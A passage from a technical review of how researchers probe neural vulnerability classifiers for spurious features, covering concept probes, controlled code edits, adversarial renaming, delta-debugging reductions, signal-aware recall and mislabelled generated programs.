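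Ferretti and Saletta searched for programs that maximised the concept, using a grammar that adds no flaw, and counted all the resulting programs as safe. This was meant to reveal concepts that cause false alarms. They also searched for programs that minimised the concept, using a grammar that puts the flaw in every program, to find out whether the classifier misses flaws when the concept is weak.

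Four concepts, two classifiers and two directions make 16 experiments. Each ran for 12 generations of 200 programs and produced about 2,200 different ones. Ferretti and Saletta pooled the programs from all generations of an experiment, split them into halves by distance, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each half. In this table, which follows Saletta's thesis, the first number in each cell is the accuracy on the half with the stronger concept and the second is the accuracy on the other half:

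| Concept | CWE-789, vulnerable | CWE-789, safe | CWE-369, vulnerable | CWE-369, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.2 / ~0 | 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Brackets | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.2 / ~0 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Complexity | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Many-to-many | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.5 |

The CWE-789 classifier caught essentially all the vulnerable programs. However, the search in the cast experiment never reached a negative distance, so even the half of the programs with the weaker cast concept was on the cast side. The result therefore doesn't show how the classifier performs without casts. On safe programs, the classifier was slightly more accurate when casts, brackets or complexity were strong.

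The many-to-many concept had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.5, so half of the safe programs in which this concept was strong caused a false alarm. Ferretti and Saletta call this an anomaly that deserves further investigation. The concept may be more related to the task than they assumed, possibly because a method that returns an array often allocates it first, and the classifier is meant to detect dangerous allocations.

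The CWE-369 classifier did much worse, detecting at most 30% of the planted divisions by zero. It detected almost none when the brackets concept was weak and 20%, or roughly 220 of 1,100 programs, when it was strong. The figures for casts were the same, and for the many-to-many concept detection rose from 10% to 30%. On safe programs, strengthening the same three concepts lowered accuracy from 60% to 30% for casts, from 60% to 40% for brackets, and from 50% to 20% for many-to-many. Complexity made no difference on either vulnerable or safe programs.

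For three of the four concepts, the classifier answered "vulnerable" more often when the signal was stronger, whether or not the program had a planted flaw, as one would expect from a misconception. On average across all its cells, the classifier flagged half of the safe programs and fewer than a fifth of the vulnerable ones. The search had pushed the safe programs towards the concepts and the vulnerable ones away from them, so the classifier seems to have responded to the concepts, or something that varies with them, more than to the flaw.

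The training data may explain this. The safe examples appear to have been flawless methods from every CWE category except 369 and 789. (The text calls them positive examples, presumably by mistake.) If so, the CWE-369 classifier was given no properly guarded divisions from the CWE-369 files, and it could score well in training by recognising what those files look like.

Newer evidence suggests that this would be easier to learn. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear separators to the activations of eight code language models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Each separator was scored by the chance that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing would give 0.5. The median score for telling two types of vulnerability apart was 0.877, while the best score for telling vulnerable C functions from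 repaired ones was 0.648. These models are larger than CuBERT and the programming language is different, so the results make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

The results from the evolved programs also conflict with many values of $S$. All the vulnerable CWE-789 methods were on the cast side, but a stronger cast signal went with fewer alarms on safe programs. For CWE-369, complexity had an $S$ of 0.82 and no visible effect. The many-to-many concept had the lowest $S$ in the table, 0.15, yet the share of safe programs that caused an alarm rose from 50% to 80% when this concept was strong. Such conflicts should be rare if $S$ measured influence.

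### Other differences between the two halves

The evolved programs are better evidence than $S$ because they involve the classifier's answers. But when a search maximises a concept, programs from later generations tend to land in the half of the pool where the concept is stronger, and earlier ones in the weaker half. The halves then also differ in anything else that changes during evolution, such as program length.

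The programs in a pool are also related. The total of about 2,200 is consistent with a single run of 12 × 200 programs with duplicates removed, and many of the 220 detections could descend from a few ancestors. Repeating each experiment from different starting populations would show how much the accuracies vary.

A large distance also doesn't guarantee that the concept is present in the code. Ferretti and Saletta fitted the separators to Juliet methods, whereas the evolved programs are grammatical but meaningless. So the search may find strange programs that produce a strong cast signal without containing more casts, much as evolved pictures can fool an image classifier. A short script could check this by counting casts and brackets in both halves. For concepts this simple, the count could replace the distance as the fitness measure. The distance is more useful for concepts that people can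 illustrate with examples but can't easily define in code.

The direction of each separator is uncertain. In a space of 524,288 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate 200 programs perfectly, even when their labels are random. The 50% accuracy on random labels must therefore have been measured on programs not used for fitting, and the same is presumably true of the accuracies on the real concepts. But many hyperplanes with somewhat different directions fit the same few programs.

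It is unclear how many programs there were, because Ferretti and Saletta give 100 with each concept and 100 without it when they describe the method, but 1,000 of each when they report the results. The difference matters because Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of these vectors falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so 1,000 examples would give about a tenth of the variance that 100 do. They also warn that scores that count signs can stay unstable even with large samples, because a tiny change can flip the sign of an example near zero. They studied the scores of Kim and colleagues, but $S$ also counts signs. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors per concept and accept the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5, whereas Ferretti and Saletta steered each search with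 a single separator.

A separator can also pick up more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked first. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. Some entanglement is unavoidable in Java. For example, the header `int[] f(int[] a)` makes a method many-to-many and contains four square brackets. Nicolson and colleagues also show that a concept's vector can have different effects in different layers and can depend on where in a picture the concept appears. Ferretti and Saletta's separators have different weights for each of CuBERT's 512 token positions, so they might respond mainly to casts where Juliet's methods usually have them.

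Finally, a person has to think of the concepts. If the classifier relies on something that nobody listed, this method won't find it directly. Ferretti and Saletta acknowledge this and suggest also trying concepts that seem irrelevant, because a network may have learned something no expert would expect. Automatic labelling removes only part of the work. *ConceptCoder* (2026) describes a static analyser that labels program statements with seven concepts that people chose, so that language models can learn to recognise these concepts while they learn to detect vulnerabilities.

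### Changing only the concept

Correlated concepts cause trouble even with perfect separators. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a classifier that has learned to recognise lines. If lines and colour go together in the data, colour gets a high score too. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) proposes intervening on the concept and comparing the outputs:

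$$\text{effect of } c = E[f \mid do(c = 1)] - E[f \mid do(c = 0)]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output, and $do(c = 1)$ means that the researcher puts the concept into the input while leaving the rest alone. For pictures this usually takes a second network that can redraw them. In code, a small edit can be enough. This method divides by zero if a caller passes 0 for `n`:

```java
int share(int total, int n) {
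    return total / n;
}
```

Replacing the last expression with `total / (int) n` adds a cast that does nothing, because `n` is already an integer. Adding `if (n == 0) return 0;` before the division removes the flaw. These two edits give four versions of the method, with and without the flaw and with and without the cast. If the classifier's output differs between two versions that both have the flaw or both lack it, the difference must come from the cast or from the act of editing.

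In a hypothetical test of this kind with 200 different methods, adding the cast to the versions without the flaw changes 46 answers from "safe" to "vulnerable" and four from "vulnerable" to "safe". The cast therefore raises the false alarm rate by 42 / 200, or 21 percentage points. If casts didn't matter, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be below one in a billion. As a control, the researcher could write `total / (n)`, which adds parentheses but no cast. If this changed about as many answers, the classifier would be reacting to unusual punctuation rather than to casts.

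The flawed versions need the same comparison. If a cast changes the classifier's answer on one of them from "safe" to "vulnerable", the new answer is correct, but for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Comparing each flawed version with its repaired twin also shows whether the classifier responds to the flaw at all, which the averages for CWE-369 give reason to doubt.

A similar test is possible for brackets. A method can store `a[i]` in a variable and use the variable six times, or write out `a[i]` each time. The second version has ten more brackets but behaves the same, as long as nothing changes the array or the index in between. Many-to-many is harder to isolate. One can wrap a method's input and output in arrays of length one, but this also adds brackets, so the test needs a third version with the same number of brackets and no arrays in the header.

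Pairs can also reveal more than isolated programs. Melo and colleagues calculated a "vulnerability direction" from the average activations of vulnerable and repaired functions. In 87% to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable function was further along this direction than its repaired twin, but the two groups overlap so much that no single threshold separates them. $S$ depends only on which side of a fixed boundary a program is on. This may therefore be much less informative than whether the program is further along the direction than its twin.

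In these pairs, vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average. Removing the effect of length left the result for isolated functions almost unchanged, at 0.64 to 0.66. Melo and colleagues caution that the direction may partly reflect general traces of code changes, since one function in each pair is always the repaired version. An edit unrelated to security, like the extra parentheses above, would help distinguish these traces from signs of vulnerability.

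### Generating the pairs automatically

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes classifiers outside the code domain that represent an input as a set of named concepts and can themselves generate a changed set that leads to a different class.

*Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) starts from programs with known behaviour and generates variants by rule. Each edit must have a predictable effect on the correct answer, produce valid and reasonably natural code, and change as little as possible besides the chosen concept. The last condition can't be met perfectly, because every edit to a program changes many of its properties at once.

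Hooda and colleagues use rules that negate an `if`-`else` condition and swap its branches, swap independent statements, rename variables, or give a variable a new name from its second definition onwards. They ran tests to confirm that these changes preserve what the program does. They then cut off the original and the variant at the same place and asked ten language models to complete both. If a model handles the concept properly, its completions should pass the tests equally often for both versions.

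Swapping independent statements changed the pass rate by 5% to 13%, depending on the model and the dataset. Flipping an `if`-`else` changed it by 16% to 33%. Larger models were generally less affected. These models write code rather than classify it, but the same pairs could be used to test a vulnerability classifier by recording its answer instead of the test result.

Hooda and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data of the model StarCoder, where `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. When a flip replaced `>` with `<=`, correctness fell by 16.9%, while the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5%. For `==` and `!=`, and for `<` and `>=`, replacing the more common operator with the rarer one also lowered correctness more than the reverse. This suggests that the model depends partly on how familiar a condition looks.

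## What do edits and deletions in existing programs show about the features a classifier uses?

Controlled edits test a feature that researchers already suspect the classifier uses. When they don't have one in mind, they can have a program try many small changes to real functions and see which ones affect the classifier's prediction. One approach edits a function without changing its behavior and checks whether the prediction changes. Another deletes code as long as the prediction stays the same, so the remaining code is enough to produce it. Both have an advantage over evolving programs from scratch because the dataset already gives the correct class of each function.

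### Searching for an edit that changes the verdict

Renaming alone offers far too many possibilities to try them all. With a vocabulary of 1,000 names, a function with ten variables has about $10^{30}$ renamings. Search methods differ in how they choose what to try next:

| Search | How it chooses the next edit | What it needs from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | The verdict |
| Coverage-guided | Prefers edits that activate previously inactive units | The activations |
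| Gradient-guided | Calculates which name should move the output most | The weights |
| Evolutionary | Varies the edited programs that have moved the output furthest | The output probability |

Coverage guidance comes from ordinary software testing, where a tool keeps an input if it makes the program execute new code. *CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to networks that name or summarise methods. The tool has ten kinds of edit, such as duplicating an assignment or adding and then subtracting the same number. It tries all ten on a method and keeps the variant that activates the most new units. It stops after three edits because after ten, about 60% of the code would be inserted. The tests lowered code2vec's performance by 28%. But the search doesn't use the network's answers to choose edits, so it selects for unfamiliar internal behaviour, whether or not the network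 makes a mistake.

Yefet and colleagues used gradients to guide edits that fooled both code2vec and a network for C#. The C# network correctly filled a gap in a method called `Equals`, but it chose the wrong field after they renamed a local variable in a different method. Its choice therefore depended on a name that has no bearing on what belongs in the gap.

A success rate means different things depending on the type of search. With random edits, it estimates how often an ordinary change flips the verdict. With a guided search, it measures how often the search finds at least one change that does. The two rates can be very different. If one renaming in 100 flips the verdict, a search that tries 300 independent renamings has a 95% chance of finding one that does.

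### Renaming and unreachable code in a convolutional network

In *Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers* (2023), Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti used an evolutionary search to diagnose an older vulnerability classifier. They trained a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a sequence of tokens, to recognise CWE-119, the reading or writing of memory outside a buffer's bounds. The network followed a design that Russell and colleagues published in 2018.

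The search started from 1,133 vulnerable C functions and tried to lower the network's output for each one. It used mutation but no crossover. In each generation, mutated copies of the variants with the lowest outputs replaced the whole population. In two versions of the experiment, a mutation renamed identifiers consistently, and in the other two it added a block of code that can never run. Mercuri and colleagues tried four mutation rates, with three runs each, and reported the run with the lowest success:

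| Edit | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Names from about 450,000 English words | 96.1–100% |
| Names from a list of 33 words | 99.7–100% |
| Unreachable code without a flaw | 90.0–99.5% |
| Unreachable code that would be flawed if it ran | 90.0–99.6% |

If the edits preserved behaviour, every function still contained its flaw, so the network's predictions depended heavily on text unrelated to the flaw. However, Mercuri and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,133 functions the network flagged before the edits, so the reversals might include functions that it had already missed.

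The results also apply only to this copy of the network, which must have received the actual names as input. The original received placeholders instead of identifiers, so the choice of variable name could not have affected its output.

The experiments with unreachable code suggest that the contents of the added block hardly mattered. If the network responded mainly to flawed code, adding blocks of it should have kept the output high, but the search succeeded equally often with flawed and unflawed blocks. At the lowest mutation rate, it needed about 75 generations with flawed blocks and 65 with unflawed ones. The network may have responded mostly to the extra length or to the changed ending of the function. Adding blocks of different lengths with the same kind of content would help distinguish these two explanations.

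### Do frequent names prove a misconception?

Mercuri and colleagues also counted the names that appeared in the variants that reversed a verdict. In the experiment with 33 words, `out_of_bounds` and `out_of_bounds_write` were always among the most frequent. They conclude that the network was particularly sensitive to security-related terms, and that this could point to a bias from training.

Surprisingly, these names were associated with a verdict of "safe", since the search was lowering the probability of "vulnerable". Perhaps the network learned this association because code that mentions bounds often checks them. That would be a misconception, since a variable's name doesn't prevent an overflow, but the counts alone can't establish that the network learned it.

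More than half of the 33 words in the vocabulary concern memory or security, so such words would be prominent in the results even if the network ignored names. If each function had ten names, random renaming would put each word into about 343 of the 1,133 functions. A word's count is informative only if it is clearly above such a baseline.

The large vocabulary has the opposite problem, because ten names in each of 1,133 functions make only 11,330 draws from 450,000 words. Random draws would produce about 140 words that occur more than once, and a ranking of the most frequent names would consist of these chance repeats. In the experiment, the counts varied widely between runs, as one would expect if chance played a large part.

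Evolution can also make a name common even if it has no effect. When a variant has a low output, its descendants inherit all its names, although perhaps only one of them had any effect. This is especially likely to make a useless name look common if the count includes several related variants.

Mercuri and colleagues do not report a comparison with random renaming, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. It may not have contributed much, because with the short list and the highest mutation rate, it reached its target output of 0.1 after about two generations. Many random renamings might also have reached that output. If so, the network depended on the original names rather than on any particular new ones.

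Still, the same few names led the short list in all three runs, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Either the network responds to these names or something else about them gives them an advantage, possibly their length. `out_of_bounds_write` is the only name on the list with four parts, and `out_of_bounds` is one of two with three. If the preprocessor splits names at underscores, these names add more tokens to the function than `x` or `buffer` does.

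A controlled substitution test could settle the question. It needs vulnerable functions that the classifier flags and that were not used in the search. The researcher picks one variable in each function in advance, makes 100 copies of the function, and renames the variable to the suspected name in one copy and to control names in the other 99. The control names, such as `end_of_lines_read`, should match the suspected name in length, number of parts and frequency in the training data, but have no connection with security.

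Suppose the control names reverse between 4% and 11% of the verdicts. If `out_of_bounds_write` reverses 9%, it is no different from other long names. If it reverses 30%, the network responds to this name in particular. A name with no special effect would have only a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100 names. The controls' average also measures how sensitive the classifier is to renaming in general.

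Making the same substitution in safe functions that the classifier wrongly flags would show whether the name also removes false alarms. If it does, the network treats the name as evidence of safety regardless of the surrounding code.

### Deleting code while the verdict holds

Delta debugging is a method for shortening an input while preserving some property of it. It began as a way to handle crash reports for the Mozilla browser, which often included long web pages of which only a small part caused the crash. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) applied it to vulnerability classifiers, shortening a program while the classifier still labeled it "vulnerable".

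The method splits the input into two parts and tests each part alone. If one of them has the property, the method discards the rest and starts again with that part. If neither does, it splits the input into four parts, then tests each part alone and the input with each part removed. If none of these has the property, it keeps doubling the number of parts until each is a single element. The result is *1-minimal*: removing any one of the remaining elements would destroy the property.

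Take this invented C function:

```c
1   void label(int n) {
2       char buf[8];
3       int i = 0;
4       int total = 5;
5       total = total + n;
6       buf[n] = 'x';
7       i = total;
8       log_call("label");
9       show(n);
10  }
```

The flaw is in line 6, which writes outside the buffer if `n` is 8 or more. Suppose that a classifier correctly outputs "vulnerable", but that it would do so for any function that declares an array and calls `log_call`. Nobody knows this yet. The reduction always keeps lines 1 and 10, and it accepts a shorter program only if it compiles and the classifier still outputs "vulnerable":

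| Lines kept from 2 to 9 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | "Safe" |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | Does not compile, as `buf` is missing |
| Any of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 | "Safe" or does not compile |
| All except 2–3 | Does not compile |
| All except 4–5 | Does not compile, as `total` is missing |
| All except 6–7 | "Vulnerable", so lines 6 and 7 go |
| 2, 3, 8, 9 | "Vulnerable", so lines 4 and 5 go |
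| 2, 8, 9 | "Vulnerable", so line 3 goes |
| 2, 8 | "Vulnerable", so line 9 goes |
| 2 or 8 alone | "Safe", so the reduction stops |

The table omits some failed attempts from the later rounds. The reduced function declares a buffer, writes a log entry and returns. It never writes to the buffer, so it has no overflow, but the classifier still labels it vulnerable. The overflow was therefore unnecessary for that label, and the two remaining lines were sufficient.

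The flaw may still have influenced the classifier's output. A classifier might flag a function either for an unchecked write or for the combination of an array and a log call. The reduction would give the same result if it happened to delete the write first. To find out whether the flaw also matters, one has to repair line 6 in the full function and see whether the output changes.

Suneja and colleagues reduced programs token by token, requiring each shorter program to contain either the original flaw or no flaw. Otherwise, the deletions might create a new vulnerability that the classifier would be right to report. In one example, a function copies an 11-character string into a buffer that holds ten. A convolutional network with an F1 score of 97% on such data correctly flagged the function, but it also flagged the reduced version, in which the copying loop is empty.

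### Signal-aware Recall

Recall treats all correct detections alike, whatever they depend on. Suneja and colleagues therefore divide the true positives into two groups. $TP'$ is the number whose reduced program still contains the original flaw, and $FN'$ is the number whose reduced program does not. $FN$ is the number of vulnerable functions that the classifier missed in the first place. Signal-aware Recall (SAR) counts only the first group as successes:

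$$\text{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP' + FN' + FN}$$

If a classifier catches 80 of 100 vulnerable functions, and 50 of the 80 reduced programs still contain the flaw, recall is 80% and SAR is 50%.

They tested a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (RNN), which reads tokens in order, and a graph network (GNN), which receives a graph of the code's structure. One dataset was s-bAbI, a collection of generated C programs with buffer overflows. Another was the C and C++ version of Juliet. The third consisted of 6,728 real functions from five open-source projects on GitHub. Each cell gives recall and then SAR, in per cent:

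| Dataset | CNN | RNN | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4 / 58.4 | 95.9 / 59.6 | 99.7 / 62.7 |
| Juliet | 99.9 / 77.0 | 98.6 / 76.0 | 99.9 / 76.8 |
| GitHub | 54.9 / 46.2 | 61.8 / 52.4 | 69.8 / 60.8 |

For more than a third of the correct detections on s-bAbI, the classifiers still reported a flaw after it had been removed. Variable names can't fully explain this, because the CNN and the RNN received placeholders instead of the programmer's names, and their SAR was about as low as that of the GNN, which received the actual names. Hiding names from a classifier can prevent one kind of misconception, but the classifier can still use other irrelevant features.

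The gap between recall and SAR is smallest on the real functions, but the classifiers labelled only 57% to 60% of the GitHub functions correctly. The gap may be larger on artificial datasets because they offer more shortcuts. On s-bAbI and Juliet, the three networks agreed on more than 90% of the detections that depended on the flaw, although their designs are very different. Suneja and colleagues attribute this agreement to dataset peculiarities that all three had learned.

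Part of the agreement may come from the method itself. The average reduction on Juliet was 38.8% for the CNN and 38.9% for the other two networks. Such similar figures would be surprising if the reduction stopped mainly where the next deletion would have removed code that each network relied on. They are more likely if it usually stopped where the next deletion would have prevented the program from compiling, and Suneja and colleagues name the requirement that programs compile as the main obstacle. About 14% of the Juliet functions that the CNN detected could not be shortened at all, mostly because they included Windows files that the researchers' Linux system lacked. These functions still contain their flaws, so they presumably count in the network's favour.

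SAR should be treated as an upper bound for two further reasons. Suneja and colleagues note that a 1-minimal program isn't necessarily the shortest one that preserves the verdict, and a shorter one might lack the flaw. A classifier can also pass the test with a crude rule. If it flagged every write to an array, the reduced version of `label` would contain `buf[n] = 'x'`, and the detection would count as aware of the flaw, even though the classifier would also flag the harmless `buf[0] = 'x'`. SAR only measures whether the flawed code is still there, so it can't establish that the classifier distinguishes that code from sound code that looks similar.

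### What counts as the same flaw?

The score also depends on how researchers decide whether a reduced program still contains the flaw. Suneja and colleagues mainly used Infer, a static analyser. Where Infer's result for a function differed from the dataset's label, they checked whether the line with the flaw was still present. *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) shows how lenient a line check can be. In its example, a function copies data with a call that begins `memcpy(data, source, ...)`. The reduction deletes the word `memcpy`, which leaves a bracketed expression that copies nothing. A checker that compares lines still finds a partial match and counts the flaw as detected by the classifier.

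SAR depends heavily on the choice of checker. For a GNN trained on about 32,000 Juliet functions, SAR was 48.4% with the original combination of checks and 12.8% with Infer alone, while recall was 99.9% in both cases. A strict checker can make SAR too low, because Infer may miss a real flaw in an unusual fragment. SAR is therefore a fair comparison between classifiers only if the dataset and the checker are the same.

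Suneja and colleagues also looked for what the failures had in common, since a shared trait could indicate a blind spot. They trained several versions of the GNN on s-bAbI, adding different numbers of reduced programs to the training data. Of the functions that passed the signal-awareness test in every version, 23% had a loop, compared with 88% of those that failed in every version. Loops may therefore be a blind spot, though the GNN had correctly flagged all of these functions as flawed. One would still have to test whether it misses more flaws in new functions with loops, or raises more false alarms on repaired ones.

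### How little code is enough?

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) uses delta debugging without requiring the shortened programs to make sense. Its tool, SIVAND, keeps programs grammatical only if the network can't process ungrammatical ones. The paper applies SIVAND to code2vec and code2seq, which predict method names, and to an RNN and a transformer that detect variable misuse.

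In one example, code2vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. A programmer could recognise it from several clues, including its parameter and a call that sets up the screen. SIVAND reduced the method to this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The network still predicted `onCreate`, with a probability of 0.79. A call to a method of that name was all it needed.

On average, Rabin and colleagues could delete 61% to 62% of the removable tokens from inputs to the naming networks. For variable misuse, they could delete 94% for the RNN and 89% for the transformer. These percentages exclude tokens that the tool had to keep, which in the misuse task included every occurrence of a variable, because the network outputs pointers to two of them. The RNN therefore needed almost nothing besides the variables, but its reduced inputs still contained more than 6% of the function.

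A small part of a program can be good evidence of a bug. In a Python function called `modified_time`, the variable `mtime` appears where the programmer needed `name`, before the function assigns `mtime` a value. The RNN's reduced program keeps the place where the function passes the wrong variable. The transformer's keeps the later assignment to `mtime`, which is odd for a variable already in use. A programmer might mention either clue when explaining the bug. Rabin and colleagues call them shortcuts because the networks gave the same answer after nearly all the other code was removed.

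The amount of code left also doesn't indicate whether a prediction is correct. Across all the networks, SIVAND removed an average of 62.9% from inputs with correct predictions and 64.8% from inputs with wrong ones.

This method cannot identify some features. Rabin and colleagues point out that a network might use a property such as the number of lines. Every deletion changes that property, so the reduction would stop early and leave a large program with no obvious clue in it. This is a serious limitation for vulnerability detection, where simple measurements of size and structure can match the scores of code language models. It is better to test for such features by changing the program's length directly, for instance by adding harmless statements.

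### Sufficient and necessary code

SIVAND looks for code that is sufficient for a prediction. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) argue in *WheaCha* that sufficiency doesn't show that the network depends on that code. In their main example, a network correctly predicts the name `addItem` for a method that adds something to a list. The statement `log("Add item;")` alone produces the same prediction. But when they delete it from the full method, the prediction and its probability barely change, so the network doesn't depend on it.

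They call the decisive part of a program its *wheat* and the rest *chaff*. Let $M(P)$ be the prediction for program $P$, and let $P \setminus W$ be the program without the part $W$. Then $W$ is wheat if it is the smallest part that meets both conditions:

$$M(W) = M(P) \qquad M(P \setminus W) \neq M(P)$$

The expression `mItems.add()` is enough on its own for the network to predict `addItem`, and removing it changes the prediction. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report that deleting the code that SIVAND identifies almost never changes a network's prediction.

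They also explain why delta debugging can get stuck. It works best if a program keeps the desired property when more code is added around the decisive part, just as a web page that crashes a browser usually still does so with more text. Neural networks don't behave so regularly. In the `addItem` example, delta debugging stopped at a fragment with three statements because removing any remaining piece changed the network's prediction, although `mItems.add()` alone would have been enough.

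Their own tool tests single statements first, then pairs, then groups of three, and then removes or replaces details within the best candidate. Over more than a million programs, it never needed a group larger than three. The wheat it found had 6 to 10 tokens on average, compared with 10 to 17 for delta debugging under the same two conditions.

Wang and colleagues called wheat *lexical* if each statement in it was a single identifier, *syntactic* if it contained at least one larger expression, and *semantic* if the prediction also depended on information about how data flows through the program. Only two of the four networks received that information.

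| Network | Task | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Naming methods | 50–59% | 41–50% | Not applicable |
| seq-GNN | Naming methods | 64–78% | 22–33% | 1–3% |
| GGNN | Variable misuse | 53% | 46% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT | Describing code | 49% | 51% | Not applicable |

Even the networks that received data-flow information rarely depended on it. But three of the four networks name or describe code, and identifiers are legitimate evidence for those tasks. For example, `addItem` may well be a good name for a method that calls `mItems.add`. Only the GGNN looks for bugs, and none of the four detects vulnerabilities. The table therefore shows how simple the evidence was, but it doesn't show how often that evidence was irrelevant. Suneja and colleagues provide more direct evidence about vulnerability classifiers, because they tested whether the flaw itself was necessary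 for the prediction.

### Are reduced programs too strange to be informative?

Programmers don't write functions like `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. A network's answer to such a fragment could be arbitrary, so it might be weak evidence of how the network processes ordinary code. Requiring reduced programs to compile makes them less strange, but a loop with an empty body or an unused value in brackets is still unlike most training examples.

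Wang and colleagues tested this objection by adding fragments to the training data. They generated the fragments from the training programs and asked 458 students and 84 professional developers whether each one fitted the label of its original program. A fragment kept its label only if two people agreed, and the others received a new label. For one Java dataset, this added about 337,000 fragments to 665,000 training programs. They then retrained the networks and repeated the analysis on the test programs.

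WheaCha found exactly the same wheat before and after retraining for 92.5% to 97.3% of the programs, while SIVAND's results matched for only 38% to 46%. The objection therefore applies to some extent to explanations that rest on sufficiency alone, but much less to WheaCha. WheaCha is probably less affected because its second condition removes only a few tokens from a complete program, so the network receives nearly normal code.

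The retraining test is somewhat biased toward confirming the original finding, because Wang and colleagues kept the labels of approved fragments and so taught the networks that these small pieces were enough for the answer. This bias can't explain all of the agreement, since SIVAND's explanations changed a great deal in the same retrained networks. But no comparable test supports the SAR figures, which come from other networks and another task.

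The main worry with a vulnerability classifier is that it may output "vulnerable" for almost any odd fragment. SAR would then be low even if the classifier used the flaw in complete functions. To check this, one can randomly cut safe functions down to compilable fragments about the size of the reduced vulnerable functions. If the classifier flags 5% of these fragments, its verdicts on the reduced vulnerable functions are informative, but if it flags 70%, those verdicts mostly reflect its response to strange code.

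A better check is to make a controlled edit in ordinary code. For the ten-line example, the researcher could take complete, safe functions that declare an array and add a harmless log call, using a call to another harmless function as the control. If the log call causes many more false alarms than the control call, the misconception also affects the kind of program the classifier was built to judge.

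## When the classifier and the expected answer disagree, which is wrong?

A count of false alarms on safe functions is only meaningful if those functions really are safe. Suppose a generator expands a grammar that plants no flaws, produces this Java method and labels it "safe". A classifier for division by zero outputs "vulnerable" with a probability of 0.94.

```java
int mix(int x, int y) {
    int a = x - 3;
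    int b = y * 2;
    if (b > 7) { a = a + b; }
    return b / a;
}
```

If `x` is 3 and `y` is 0, then `a` is 0 and the last line divides by zero, so Java throws an exception. The classifier is right and the recorded class is wrong. A researcher who only compared the two would have counted `mix` as evidence of a blind spot.

There are five possible explanations for such a disagreement:

- The classifier has made a mistake.
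- The generator has accidentally put a real defect into the program.
- The program came from a dataset that had already labelled it wrongly.
- The answer depends on something outside the program's text, such as the code that calls it.
- The program is so unlike real code that a mistake on it hardly matters.

Several of these can be true at once. Telling them apart requires knowing the correct class from a source other than the classifier, and every such source has its own weaknesses.

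### Labels fixed by a grammar

In *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, the grammar alone determined the class of each evolved program. Ferretti and Saletta assumed that programs without a planted flaw were safe because their grammar produces meaningless code, which may not compile or run.

But a meaningless program can still contain a defect, as `mix` does. If the grammar can place an expression that may be zero after `/` or `%`, some of their "safe" programs may contain this kind of defect, and the assumption gives those programs the wrong label. A grammar could prevent this by allowing only nonzero constants as divisors, but then the probes would never test whether the classifier recognises a properly guarded variable divisor. Similarly, if a grammar allows `new int[x]` with no limit on `x`, some of its "safe" methods can request far too much memory.

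Planted flaws can fail in the opposite direction:

```java
int plant(int x) {
    if (x != x) { x = 10 / 0; }
    return x;
}
```

The method contains an obvious division by zero, but the division never runs because an integer always equals itself. Evolution readily produces such conditions. For example, one Python program evolved for CuBERT has a loop that begins `while y!=y`. In this case, "vulnerable" only means the text contains a suspicious construct.

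Accidental defects can distort the results considerably. Let $q$ be the share of "safe" programs that really contain the flaw, $r$ the share of real flaws that the classifier catches, and $a$ its false alarm rate on programs that are truly safe. The apparent false alarm rate is then

$$q\,r + (1 - q)\,a$$

For $q = 0.3$, $r = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$, this comes to 34%, more than three times the true rate. A classifier that is better at finding real flaws will look worse by this measure.

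This probably doesn't explain the poor results of the CWE-369 classifier, which flagged half of the "safe" programs but caught fewer than a fifth of the planted flaws. Unless it was much better at recognising accidental flaws than planted ones, most of its alarms on "safe" programs must have been false.

### Edits that change more than the text

A generator can also start from a program whose class is known and apply a semantics-preserving transformation, an edit that changes the text but not the behaviour. The new program has the same class as the original, provided the edit works as intended.

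Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked whether published transformations preserve a program's behavior. They found 94 different transformations in 28 publications. The most common was renaming variables, which 25 of the publications used. They then took 39 transformations from the code of four publications, applied them to C and C++ functions from Devign, and inspected up to 20 results of each by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one result that behaved differently from the original function.

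One faulty transformation moves the declaration of a variable into a loop. The following invented code clears an array from its first zero onwards:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] == 0) break;
for (; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

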